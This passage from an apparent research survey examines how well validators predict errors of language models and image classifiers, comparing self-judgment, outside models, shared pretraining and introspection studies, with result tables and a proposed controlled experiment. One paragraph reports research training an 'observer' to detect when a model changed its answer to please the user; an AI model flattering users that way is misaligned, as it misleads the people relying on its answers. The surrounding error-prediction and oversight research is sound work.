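| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
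| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |

Qwen is the better validator for both models. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to knowledge, since Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%. Knowing the right answer helps a validator little if it can't see the answer it is judging. When that answer is withheld, Qwen's lead in judging Llama shrinks from 0.087 to 0.006, while its lead in judging itself shrinks less, from 0.054 to 0.031. The remaining lead could reflect some self-knowledge, but Qwen could also be slightly better at recognising hard questions.

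Tests on smaller models support the second explanation. Given only the question, Llama3.1-8B predicted its own results better than Qwen2.5-7B predicted them (0.728 against 0.703). But Llama also predicted Qwen's results slightly better than Qwen did (0.737 against 0.730).

Fine-tuning might hide self-knowledge that a model already had, so Xiao and colleagues also tried all 25 pairings of five small models without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best validator for all five, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.84. Its lowest score was on its own answers, as was Gemma3-4B's (0.587). A misconception that leads a model to a wrong answer probably also makes that answer look right when the same model checks it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models often agree even when both are wrong, so outside validators have this problem too.

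A validator without access to the judged model's activations can still learn about the model by asking it questions. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) asked a model follow-up questions and fed the probabilities of its replies to a linear validator. The validator reliably predicted whether the model's answers were correct on question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, and sometimes outperformed linear probes on the model's activations.

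Models may lack an advantage in judging themselves only when the task is to predict correctness, which depends on facts about the world that any well-read model can check. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a test on behaviour instead, such as whether a model changed its answer to please the user. The researchers trained an "observer", a separate role within the same network as the judged model, to answer questions about that model's behaviour. Its average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger outside models trained on the same data. Poor training of those two models may explain part of the gap, because another outside model reached 0.828 by reading the transcripts without this training. The observer also beat that model, so access to the network probably helps predict some things about a model, even if it adds little when predicting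 whether its answers are right.

### What each piece of information adds

To separate the sources of predictive ability, Xiao and colleagues gave the validator either the MMLU question alone, the question with the letter of the chosen option, or the question with the model's full response. They tested two kinds of validator, both built on Qwen3-8B. A single-model validator learned from the record of the model it would judge, while the general validator learned from the combined records of eight models, ranging from Qwen2.5-3B to Qwen2.5-72B and including Llama and Gemma models. The table gives the AUROC for judging Llama3.1-8B.

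| Information about each answer | Single-model validator | General validator |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

A validator that sees only the question can use only the question's difficulty and the model's record in each subject. Adding the records of seven other models raises the score from 0.735 to 0.781, which is consistent with many of the same questions being hard for different models. In 10 MMLU subjects, the standard deviation of accuracy across all the models was below five percentage points.

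Adding the chosen letter to the validator's input lets it compare the answer with what it learned in training. This raises the AUROC by about 0.07 for both kinds of validator. Accuracy rises more for the general validator (seven percentage points, compared with four), so it seems to have learned a way of checking answers that works across models.

The gain from the full response suggests a fourth source of information, the way the model phrases its answer. "I believe the answer is 4" and a plain "4" give the same answer but may be correct at different rates. But phrasing probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The responses averaged 198 tokens, and some responses to mathematics questions contained more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning, so a validator could also have found mistakes in the reasoning.

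These steps do not separate the sources completely. The score for the question alone reflects both general difficulty and one model's weaknesses, and the chosen letter can reveal a habit, such as picking C when in doubt. Xiao and colleagues tested how much the model's identity matters by removing its name from the general validator's input, leaving only the question and the letter. AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847 and accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. The single-model validator scored 0.810 and 74.5%, so without the name the general validator kept most of its lead in AUROC but lost more than half of its lead in accuracy.

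A record of a model's past answers can also help without fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B five similar past questions, with the judged model's graded responses, before asking how likely a new response was to be right. For Gemma3-27B's answers, this raised the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796 and cut the ECE from 0.166 to 0.119. The same method did not help the smaller Qwen3-8B, so a validator apparently needs a certain level of ability to use such examples.

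### New models are easier than new datasets

The general validator had an average AUROC of 0.866 on MMLU across the eight models in its training data, compared with 0.825 for the single-model validators, and it did better on all eight. At an error rate of 5%, a program could accept 30% more of Llama3-70B's answers by using the general validator instead of Llama's own confidence.

The general validator has one advantage in this comparison, because it learned from eight times as many marked answers as any single-model validator. Xiao and colleagues checked whether the single-model validators simply needed more training. When both kinds trained until their results on held-out data stopped improving, the general validator's lead in judging Llama3.1-8B fell from 0.033 to 0.018. Longer training on one model's answers therefore made up part of the difference, but it does not provide more answers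 to learn from, so some of the remaining lead may still come from the amount of data.

The general validator also worked on two models whose answers were not in its training data. The table compares it with validators trained specifically on each of those models.

| Judged model | Validator | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Trained on Phi-3-mini | 0.853 | 0.026 |
| Phi-3-mini | General, no Phi-3-mini data | 0.876 | 0.017 |
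| Qwen3-32B | Trained on Qwen3-32B | 0.876 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3-32B | General, no Qwen3-32B data | 0.877 | 0.029 |

Phi-3-mini comes from a family of models that was absent from the training data, so the result doesn't depend on training the validator on closely related models. This is encouraging for a company that replaces its model with a new version, since the old error data may keep much of its value. But the test questions still came from MMLU, a kind of question the validator had already been trained on.

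Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, found the same pattern with a far simpler validator. They fitted logistic regressions to hand-designed features that require only query access to the model. A regression fitted for one language model also worked for others on the same dataset, without retraining.

Changing the dataset was harder. Xiao and colleagues took the general validator trained on MMLU and applied it to Llama3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA.

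| Validator | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model, trained on TriviaQA | 84.4% | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| General, trained on MMLU | 82.8% | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| General, trained on MMLU, then recalibrated | 84.4% | 0.896 | 0.031 |

The change of dataset barely affected the ranking. A general validator trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.905, only about 0.01 higher than the transferred validator. The transferred validator's probabilities were much less well calibrated, with an ECE more than four times that of the validator trained on TriviaQA.

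Recalibrating on 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 marked answers, removed most of that error. Training a validator from scratch took 10,000 or so. The smaller sample was enough only because the answers were already ranked correctly. Recalibration also requires someone to notice that the dataset has changed and to mark some of the new answers.

The ranking was preserved here, whereas the probes of Stacey and colleagues lost about half of their PRR or more when the kind of task changed. One likely reason is that a fine-tuned language model can compare an answer with facts learned in its own training. A true statement is a correct answer in both an exam and a trivia quiz, but a pattern in another model's activations may not relate to correctness in the same way in both. MMLU and TriviaQA are also fairly similar, since both test general knowledge, and the result covers transfer between them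 in only one direction.

Training one validator on both datasets together slightly improved its ranking on each. For Llama3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.905 to 0.910, though the calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.029 to 0.046. This is more encouraging than Ha and Vo's results with probes, where pooling two datasets did not help find a rule that worked on a third. But Xiao and colleagues tested the joint validator only on the two datasets it was trained on, so it is unclear whether it would do better on new ones.

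### Weak models that predict strong ones

Xiao and colleagues' general validator has 8 billion parameters, but it predicted the errors of models with about 70 billion. For Llama3-70B, its AUROC was 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own probability that its answer was correct. A validator does not have to be as capable as the model it judges, which matters because a large validator can cost as much to run as the model.

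Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied a design that needs less computation. A small open model processes the question, and a lightweight probe on its internal representation predicts whether a stronger, closed model will answer correctly. The small model never receives the strong model's answer, so it can't check it. The method has to rely on the question's difficulty and on the graded answers used to train the probe.

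One study tested 15 small models as predictors of two strong models' mistakes on six benchmarks. With Llama3-8B as the predictor, the AUROC was 0.834 on TriviaQA but only 0.643 on MMLU. Predictions were also weaker on benchmarks that demand a lot of reasoning, such as SuperGPQA. This may be because the name of an obscure person or place can show that a trivia question is hard, while the difficulty of a reasoning problem may become apparent only when one tries to solve it.

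Zhu and colleagues found that a predictor's performance depended more on how well its representations matched the strong model's pattern of right and wrong answers than on its size, and larger predictors were not reliably better. A developer therefore has to test candidates on marked answers from the strong model rather than choose by size alone.

These probes transferred poorly to new datasets, and Zhu and colleagues recommend them only for questions like those in their error data. Together with Xiao and colleagues' results, this suggests that a validator needs access to the answer for its ranking to carry over to new datasets. The comparison is confounded, though, because Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned a whole language model instead of training a light probe, and they used records from eight models. Testing their question-only validator on TriviaQA after training it on MMLU would show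 how much access to the answer contributes.

### Predicting the mistakes of image classifiers

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, trained validators, which they call "mentors", to predict the errors of image classifiers. The validator gets the same image as the classifier but not the classifier's answer, so to predict a mistake it has to estimate both what the image shows and how the classifier will label it.

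The training procedure reflects this. The validator has two outputs, one that imitates the classifier's probabilities for all the possible labels and one that predicts whether the classifier is right. The loss combines them:

L = α L_r + (1 − α) L_d, where α = (n / N)^q

L_r is the usual cross-entropy penalty for predicting right or wrong. L_d, the distillation loss, measures how far the imitation is from the classifier's actual probabilities:

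L_d = Σ p(k) log (p(k) / m(k))

Here p(k) is the probability that the classifier gives to label k, and m(k) is the validator's prediction of that probability. If the classifier gives an image 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat while the validator predicts 0.9 and 0.1, L_d is 0.31. L_d is zero if the two match. The weight α grows as the number of completed training rounds, n, approaches the total, N. With q = 2, α is 0.25 halfway through training and 1 at the end, so training shifts from imitating the classifier to predicting its errors.

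Han and Zhang measured the predictor's accuracy separately on images the classifier got right and images it got wrong, then averaged the two, so guessing scores 50%. Without the distillation loss, accuracy fell from 64.9% to 59.3% on CIFAR-10, from 63.6% to 56.1% on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with more classes), and from 63.1% to 61.8% on ImageNet. Imitating only the classifier's chosen label, without the probabilities, came within a percentage point of the full method on all three, so most of the benefit comes from learning which label the classifier will choose.

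The kind of errors in the training data also mattered. Han and Zhang trained some validators on ordinary images, some on images with visible corruptions such as blur, and some on adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool the classifier. They tested each validator on all three kinds. Those trained on adversarial images did best on every dataset. Han and Zhang attribute this to adversarial images lying close to the classifier's decision boundary, the line between one label and another, and so revealing where it runs.

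The number of mistakes may also have contributed. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were about 97% accurate, so they made only about 200 errors on 7,000 ordinary training images, and an attack produces many more. This can't fully explain the result, because classifiers made more than 8,000 errors on ordinary ImageNet images and training on adversarial images still worked better. Adding ordinary and noisy images to the adversarial ones raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.3% to 77.5%, but it also tripled the amount of data.

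Weak attacks made better training data than strong ones. On CIFAR-10, validators trained on images whose pixels had changed by at most 1/255 of their range scored 74.3%, while those trained on changes of up to 8/255 scored 49.7%, no better than guessing. Because these levels refer to the training images, the figures compare differently trained validators and do not show one validator failing as its test images become more distorted.

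Han and Zhang's final validator, trained on weakly attacked ImageNet images, had a higher average accuracy than every method they compared it with, but its accuracy differed greatly between ordinary and adversarial images. This table compares the validator with a rule that accepts the classifier's answer if its highest probability exceeds 0.7. The classifier is a ResNet50, a standard convolutional network.

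| Test images | Classifier's own probability | Validator |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 77.5% | 73.3% |
| Four kinds of corruption, average | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| Four kinds of attack, average | 56.1% | 71.6% |

The untrained rule was better on unaltered and corrupted images. The validator's lead comes from attacks, which often make the classifier confidently wrong. An outside network with different weaknesses is valuable against attacks, but the validator would not have been worth using for everyday changes in image quality.

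The validator retained some ability on other unfamiliar images. Its accuracy was about 70% on pictures with swapped backgrounds and about 62% on sketches, cartoons and other artwork.

Han and Zhang also tested whether a validator trained on one classifier could predict the errors of another. They used ResNet50 and ViT, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The 324 validators were generally about as accurate on the other classifier as on the one they were trained on. The two classifiers work quite differently, but they fail on many of the same images. Among unaltered ImageNet test images, ViT misclassified 62% of those ResNet50 got wrong and only about 5% of those ResNet50 got right.

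A validator trained on ResNet50's errors caught 76.5% of the 561 images that only ViT got wrong, close to its 78.7% rate on images that both models got wrong. ResNet50 had classified these 561 images correctly, so a validator that had learned only ResNet50's particular weaknesses should not have flagged them. It must have learned something more general about what makes an image hard to classify.

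However, both classifiers had learned from the same datasets, and every validator started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The experiment therefore shows that error prediction can transfer between architectures when the training images are shared, but not whether the validator would have identified the hard images without that shared training.

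## What is lost when validator and model learned from different data

According to the shared-data condition, a validator is unreliable unless it has learned from data similar to the model's. Few experiments test this directly, because most compare models that differ in many ways besides their data. The evidence so far suggests that similar data often helps but is not strictly required under any of the condition's three versions.

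### Three versions of the condition

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on 10,000 of its own radiology reports and wants a validator for the model's summaries. Under the input-coverage version of the condition, the validator's error data must include marked summaries of every kind of scan the model will be used on. Under the shared-pretraining version, the validator must have started as a language model pretrained on much the same general text as the hospital's model. Under the shared-task-data version, the validator must also have trained on the 10,000 reports.

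| Version | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Input coverage | A validator fails on any kind of input that is missing from its error data | A validator that works on a kind of input for which it had no marked answers |
| Shared pretraining | Given the same error data, a validator with different pretraining fails where one with similar pretraining works | Equally good results from validators with very different pretraining |
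| Shared task data | A validator fails unless it has trained on the data that taught the model its task | A validator that works without that data |

One clear success by a validator without shared training data shows that sharing is not necessary, and one clear failure with it shows that sharing is not sufficient. Shared data can still be helpful if validators tend to do better with it. The conclusion also depends on what counts as failure, since a validator can still rank outputs correctly on new inputs but lose its calibration.

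### Two models with crossed records

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) came closest to a controlled test of shared pretraining in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained language models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. For each TriviaQA question, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They then added an output for P(IK) to the model and fine-tuned the whole network on these labels, so the validator started as a copy of the model it judged.

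A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues used two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. One, apparently the model they call A, learned from four passes through a high-quality dataset. The other, B, learned from a single pass through the same dataset, mixed with a larger collection of lower-quality web text.

The two models got many of the same questions right, so the informative cases are the 650 test questions that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the first set and 0.408 on the second. B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each validator therefore detected something specific to its own model, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

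Kadavath and colleagues then started one validator from A and one from B, and trained both on A's record of right and wrong answers. They repeated this with B's record.

| Validator starts from | Judging A: AUROC | Judging A: Brier score | Judging B: AUROC | Judging B: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.149 | 0.846 | 0.158 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.150 | 0.872 | 0.144 |

Starting the validator from B rather than A raised its AUROC by 0.026 when it judged B, but the starting point made no difference when it judged A. The results were similar when restricted to questions where the two models differed. Kadavath and colleagues call the findings "mixed but encouraging".

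The lopsided result could be explained by B being the model with the web text, since B's training data would then include all of A's and more. A validator would lose accuracy when the model has learned from text that the validator has not, but extra text in the validator's own training data would do no harm. The validator's data would therefore need to cover the model's data but would not otherwise need to resemble it.

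A duller explanation fits equally well. Suppose every validator gains a fixed amount, s, from starting as the model it judges, and that B is better than A at this task in general by an amount g. Then

s − g = 0.000 (judging A)

s + g = 0.026 (judging B)

and both s and g are 0.013. Two unknowns can always fit two differences, so the good fit is no evidence for this account, but it shows that the figures don't require self-knowledge in one model and none in the other.

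On either account the loss was small. A validator that started from A and judged B still had an AUROC of 0.846, so a mismatch in pretraining doesn't always ruin a validator. The result doesn't rule out that a larger mismatch would, because the two models' data overlapped by design. The experiment also can't separate the effect of shared data from the effect of shared weights, since a validator that starts from B has both. Separating them would require another model trained on B's data from a different random start.

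### Changing only the error data

Kadavath and colleagues also held the pretraining fixed and varied the error data. The validator again started as a copy of the model, which had 52 billion parameters, so the two shared all their pretraining. One version of the validator learned only from the model's record on TriviaQA. Another also learned from its record on arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage. Neither learned from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

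| Test | AUROC: TriviaQA only | AUROC: four tasks | Brier score: TriviaQA only | Brier score: four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The LAMBADA row shows that shared pretraining is not enough. The TriviaQA validator gave LAMBADA passages uniformly low scores, and its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.50 would get. Training on error data from LAMBADA fixed most of this without any change to the pretraining.

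The arithmetic row is evidence that a validator doesn't strictly need training data that covers its inputs. Without training on any marked answers to arithmetic problems, the validator ranked arithmetic answers better than trivia answers, perhaps because long numbers make hard sums easy to spot. Its probabilities were much less accurate than its ranking, and adding error data from arithmetic cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they moved a validator from MMLU to TriviaQA, where it still ranked answers well but was no longer well calibrated. Coverage is therefore much closer to a requirement for calibration than for ranking.

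Error data can also help on inputs it doesn't cover. Training the validator on four other tasks raised its AUROC on GSM8K from 0.624 to 0.752. But the extra variety also changed the size of its calibration error there and moved it from mostly underconfident to overconfident. Larger validators transferred better from TriviaQA to the other tasks, which suggests that ability acquired in pretraining can partly make up for missing error data.

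In a further test, the validator scored the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" at 18%. The score rose to 78% when the researchers placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the error data contained no questions with such articles. Hints for GSM8K problems had a similar effect. Correct hints raised P(IK) most, irrelevant ones lowered it, and misleading ones somewhat fooled the validator.

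Input coverage is not sufficient either. On long answers, the middle-layer probe of Stacey and colleagues had a PRR of only 0.32, even with error data from the dataset it was tested on. Error data can also cover the right inputs but come from an older version of the model, or have labels that measure the wrong thing. Input coverage is still very helpful, and it is the only safe assumption when nobody can check how a validator performs on new inputs.

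### Public and private signals

A validator with the wrong pretraining could lose two kinds of information, and Ashuach and colleagues tried to separate them. They describe the activations, h, that a model computes for a question as a combination of two parts:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

The public part reflects features of the question that any model can detect, such as its subject and the names in it, while the private part reflects the state of one model, such as whether it has retrieved a fact. A probe on another model's activations can capture the public part but not the judged model's private part. If the private part helps predict errors, a probe on the judged model's own activations should do better. Ashuach and colleagues call this advantage the "premium gap".

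The researchers found almost no such gap over whole test sets, and they suspected that the models' frequent agreement was hiding it. If Llama has retrieved a fact, Qwen probably has too, so Llama's private signal also predicts Qwen's success. A probe can therefore do well without any information private to Qwen.

They removed this substitute by testing only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On TriviaQA, that left between 1,588 and 2,320 of 10,000 questions, depending on the pair of models. They still trained the probes on all kinds of questions. A probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to detect when the other model was right and predict the opposite.

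On these questions, a model's own activations had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, but none in mathematics. Small neural-network probes gave the same pattern as linear ones. In a follow-up, Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, both as a model to judge and as a source of activations. The table gives the difference in AUROC between a model's own activations and the best activations from another model, averaged over layers.

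| Judged model | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

Ashuach and colleagues summarise the factual advantage as about 5%, but this is not 0.05 in AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

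share = (own − other) / (1 − other)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, an advantage of 0.034 is 6.8% of the distance between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. This implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the probe on the other model's activations and 0.53 for the probe on Gemma's own, so even the better probe was barely more accurate than guessing. Using the best layer instead of an average over layers raised the advantage to 0.081, but the AUROC for Gemma's own activations was still only about 0.56.

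The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliable about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. This fits the idea that the private signal comes from looking up a fact in the model's own memory. In mathematics, no depth showed a consistent advantage. On GSM1K, the other models' activations usually did better, though some of the disagreement sets there had fewer than 200 questions. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which any capable model can detect.

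The disagreement test probably exaggerates how much an outside probe loses. During training, the other model's private signal helps the probe, because the two models usually succeed and fail together. On the test questions, the other model is right exactly when the judged model is wrong, so the same signal misleads the probe. The resulting gap could not arise without private signals, but its size doesn't measure what a user would lose by switching to another model's activations. The full test sets measure that loss better. On those sets, with Qwen-3-32B included, no model's own activations led by more than 0.021 when averaged over layers, and in mathematics they never led.

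These models differ in architecture, tokenisation and fine-tuning as well as in pretraining data, so nobody can attribute the private signal to data alone. But all those differences together reduce an outside probe's performance very little, so the differences in data alone probably reduce it by no more than that.

That ceiling applies only to models whose training data differ about as much as these models' do, which may not be much. *All Entities are Not Created Equal* (2024) compares how often entities occur in large text collections with how readily a model can fill them in from context. For Qwen3-0.6B, the rank correlation was about 0.90 with counts from any of four big collections (the Pile, C4, Dolma and RedPajama), but only 0.51 with counts from BookCorpus, a collection of books. The big collections are almost interchangeable in this respect, so most popular language models may already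 meet the shared-pretraining condition for each other. If so, comparing them can't show what happens to a validator that doesn't meet it.

### Can a model predict itself better?

Experiments on introspection test the same question by having a model judge itself, so the validator has the same pretraining data and the same network as the model. If the model judges itself no better than an outside model that learned the same facts about it, then a more similar validator wouldn't help on that task.

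*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that models predicted their own behaviour more accurately than other models trained to predict it. Each model learned to answer questions about how it would respond to a prompt, without responding to it. For example, it might be asked what the second character of its answer would be, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. A second model learned to predict the first from the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. On tasks absent from the training, Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, one model's greater ability can't explain the result.

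More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving meaningfully after 10,000 examples, at about 35%. Self-prediction was also better calibrated. In a test on lists of animals, the average deviation between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after Llama was trained on itself, but only to 21.3 when another model made the predictions. However, self-prediction's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5, and the models failed on questions that depended on long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

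Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Binder's models may have differed in training data and in other ways, so a model's advantage in predicting itself might reflect those differences instead of introspection. They tested 21 open models, including versions of OLMo-2 that differ only in their random starting point. They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared its replies with the probabilities it and the other models gave the sentences. The more alike two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's probabilities. Once they accounted for this similarity, a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself.

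Song and colleagues provide the closest available comparison between a model and a twin trained on the same data, and the twin did about as well as the model. This result supports the idea that similarity helps, though the similarity could come from architecture and size as well as data. The task also differs from error prediction, and Song and colleagues did not train the models to report on themselves. Binder and colleagues found that self-prediction was poor without such training.

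For a validator that reads activations, matching the model's internal format can apparently matter more than sharing its training data. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models to describe which inputs activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. An AI judge scored the descriptions from 0 to 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own features, its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and the unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The larger Llama-3.1-70B, which presumably learned from much the same text as Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 63.9. When the researchers first trained a mapping between the activations of these two Llama-3.1 models, the 70B model's score rose to 74.1.

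The sharpest conflict between studies of Qwen and Llama models is over whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a model from the other family does. Li, Guo and colleagues added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint. Qwen3-8B was entirely right in 83.4% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 58.1%. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a much wider range of behaviour and found no advantage for self-prediction.

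Karvonen and colleagues took their examples from prompts that real users had written. An AI agent looked for odd behaviour in a model's responses and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function that returns random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama to predict whether such an edit would change a given behaviour in themselves or in each other. For each model being judged, both trained on the same 23,944 examples. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Both also came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only the transcript and no training on either model's behaviour.

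Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs. A model's access to its own states may be a fragile effect, since Binder and colleagues also found no such access when they tested hints with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Alternatively, both models may have used the training data to learn how the judged model generally behaves, and any private advantage would appear only with more data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

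Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behaviour by simulating it, working out the answer internally and then reading off its second character. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that this would count as privileged access, though not as monitoring of internal states. They also show that in two other experiments, classifiers that saw only the input could match the models' apparent self-knowledge.

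If models predict their own answers by simulating themselves, that helps explain why self-judgment is of so little use for predicting errors. Simulation can show what the answer will be, but a validator that already has the answer needs to work out whether it is true. The results of Binder and colleagues are therefore compatible with Xiao and colleagues' finding that models have no special advantage in judging their own answers.

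Shared pretraining seems to help in some settings, but it doesn't seem to be enough in any of them. It isn't strictly necessary when the validator's pretraining differs moderately from the model's, as in the tests so far, but nobody has tested validators whose pretraining lacks most of what the model learned. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) shows formally that a shared pretrained component can also make several models more likely to go wrong together.

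### Training on the same task data

Shared task data is the easiest kind of shared training data to rule out as a requirement. Kadavath and colleagues did not fine-tune the judged models on TriviaQA, but put ten example questions with answers into the prompt. The validator therefore did not need to share a task training set with the model, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.864. Xiao and colleagues' general validator also judged models whose answers it had never trained on.

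Training the validator on the same examples as the model can even do harm, which is why *DEUP* trains its error predictor only on held-out errors. Suppose the hospital's model gets 98% of its 10,000 training reports right but only 80% of new ones. A validator trained on the model's results for those training reports has only 200 mistakes to learn from, so it learns that the model is nearly always right. On new reports, its average score would be about 0.98, which is 0.18 too high.

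A validator benefits from learning on data from the same source as the model's, even if the examples differ, because that data covers the kinds of input the model receives. An exception may be task data that teaches facts found nowhere else, such as a hospital's own abbreviations. A validator that has never encountered an abbreviation can't check whether the model expanded it correctly. In Han and Zhang's image experiments, error prediction transferred between architectures that had both learned from the same images, so the experiments don't show how much this gap matters.

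### An experiment that would decide

To test shared pretraining properly, researchers would have to control the data each model is trained on. *LMEnt* (2025) is a possible starting point. It is a pretraining dataset of 3.6 billion tokens with about 400 million marked mentions of 7.3 million entities. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes how to count the times each entity has appeared in a model's training data by any point in training, and how to change those frequencies.

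The judged model would learn from the whole collection. Researchers would then train three validators with the same architecture on the same record of the judged model's errors. The first would start as a copy of the judged model. The second would start as a copy of a twin, trained on the same text with a different random initialization. The third would start as a copy of a trimmed twin, trained on the collection with every passage about, say, 2,000 chosen people and places replaced by the same amount of other text. The test would compare how well each validator does on questions about those people and places with how well it does on questions about others.

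| If error prediction depends on | Copy | Twin | Trimmed twin, chosen entities | Trimmed twin, other entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own network | Good | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Having learned from the same text | Good | Good | Worse | Good |
| The error data alone | Good | Good | Good | Good |

If the trimmed twin's AUROC fell to about 0.5 on the chosen entities, that would support the claim that shared pretraining is necessary. A fall from 0.85 to 0.80 would suggest that it helps but isn't necessary. The researchers should run the test both with and without the model's answer, since the missing text could cause different errors in each case. Without the answer, the trimmed twin might treat an unfamiliar name as a sign that the model will fail, and give scores that are too low. If it were shown the answer, it would be unable to check the facts.

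The same models could test input coverage if half of the runs left all questions about the chosen entities out of the error data. If marked answers about those entities raised the trimmed twin to the level of the other validators, coverage could make up for missing pretraining. If the twin did well without them, neither kind of data would be necessary for those questions.

To test whether shared task data is necessary, the researchers would fine-tune the judged model on half of a question set. They would then train three validators on the model's errors, one on errors from that half, one on errors from the other half and one on errors from a different set of questions. Each validator would get the same number of marked answers, and the researchers would test all three on new questions from the original source. If shared task data is necessary, only the validator trained on the first half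 will work. If the one trained on the other half does at least as well, the model and validator need at most questions from the same source, not the same examples.

All of this is practical only with small models. Commercial models are trained on thousands of times as much text as the *LMEnt* collection contains, and that text mentions most well-known entities in many different contexts. Removing every passage about a person from such a collection would be much harder, because facts about that person would remain in passages about other people.

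## When validator and model make the same errors

Many websites repeat the false story that Einstein failed mathematics at school. A model trained on these websites may repeat it, and a validator trained on the same websites will probably give that answer a high score. The main objection to the shared-data condition is that data which prepares a validator for the model's inputs can also teach it the same falsehoods the model learned.

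### Two validators with the same accuracy

In this invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong. Two validators accept or reject each answer, and each judges 800 of the 1,000 correctly.

| | Independent validator | Validator that shares the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 640 of 800 | 740 of 800 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| All answers accepted | 680 | 880 |
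| Wrong share of accepted answers | 5.9% | 15.9% |

The independent validator misjudges one answer in five, whether the model was right or wrong. The second validator makes most of its mistakes on answers the model got wrong. Without a validator, 20% of the answers would be wrong, so the second validator removes little of the risk.

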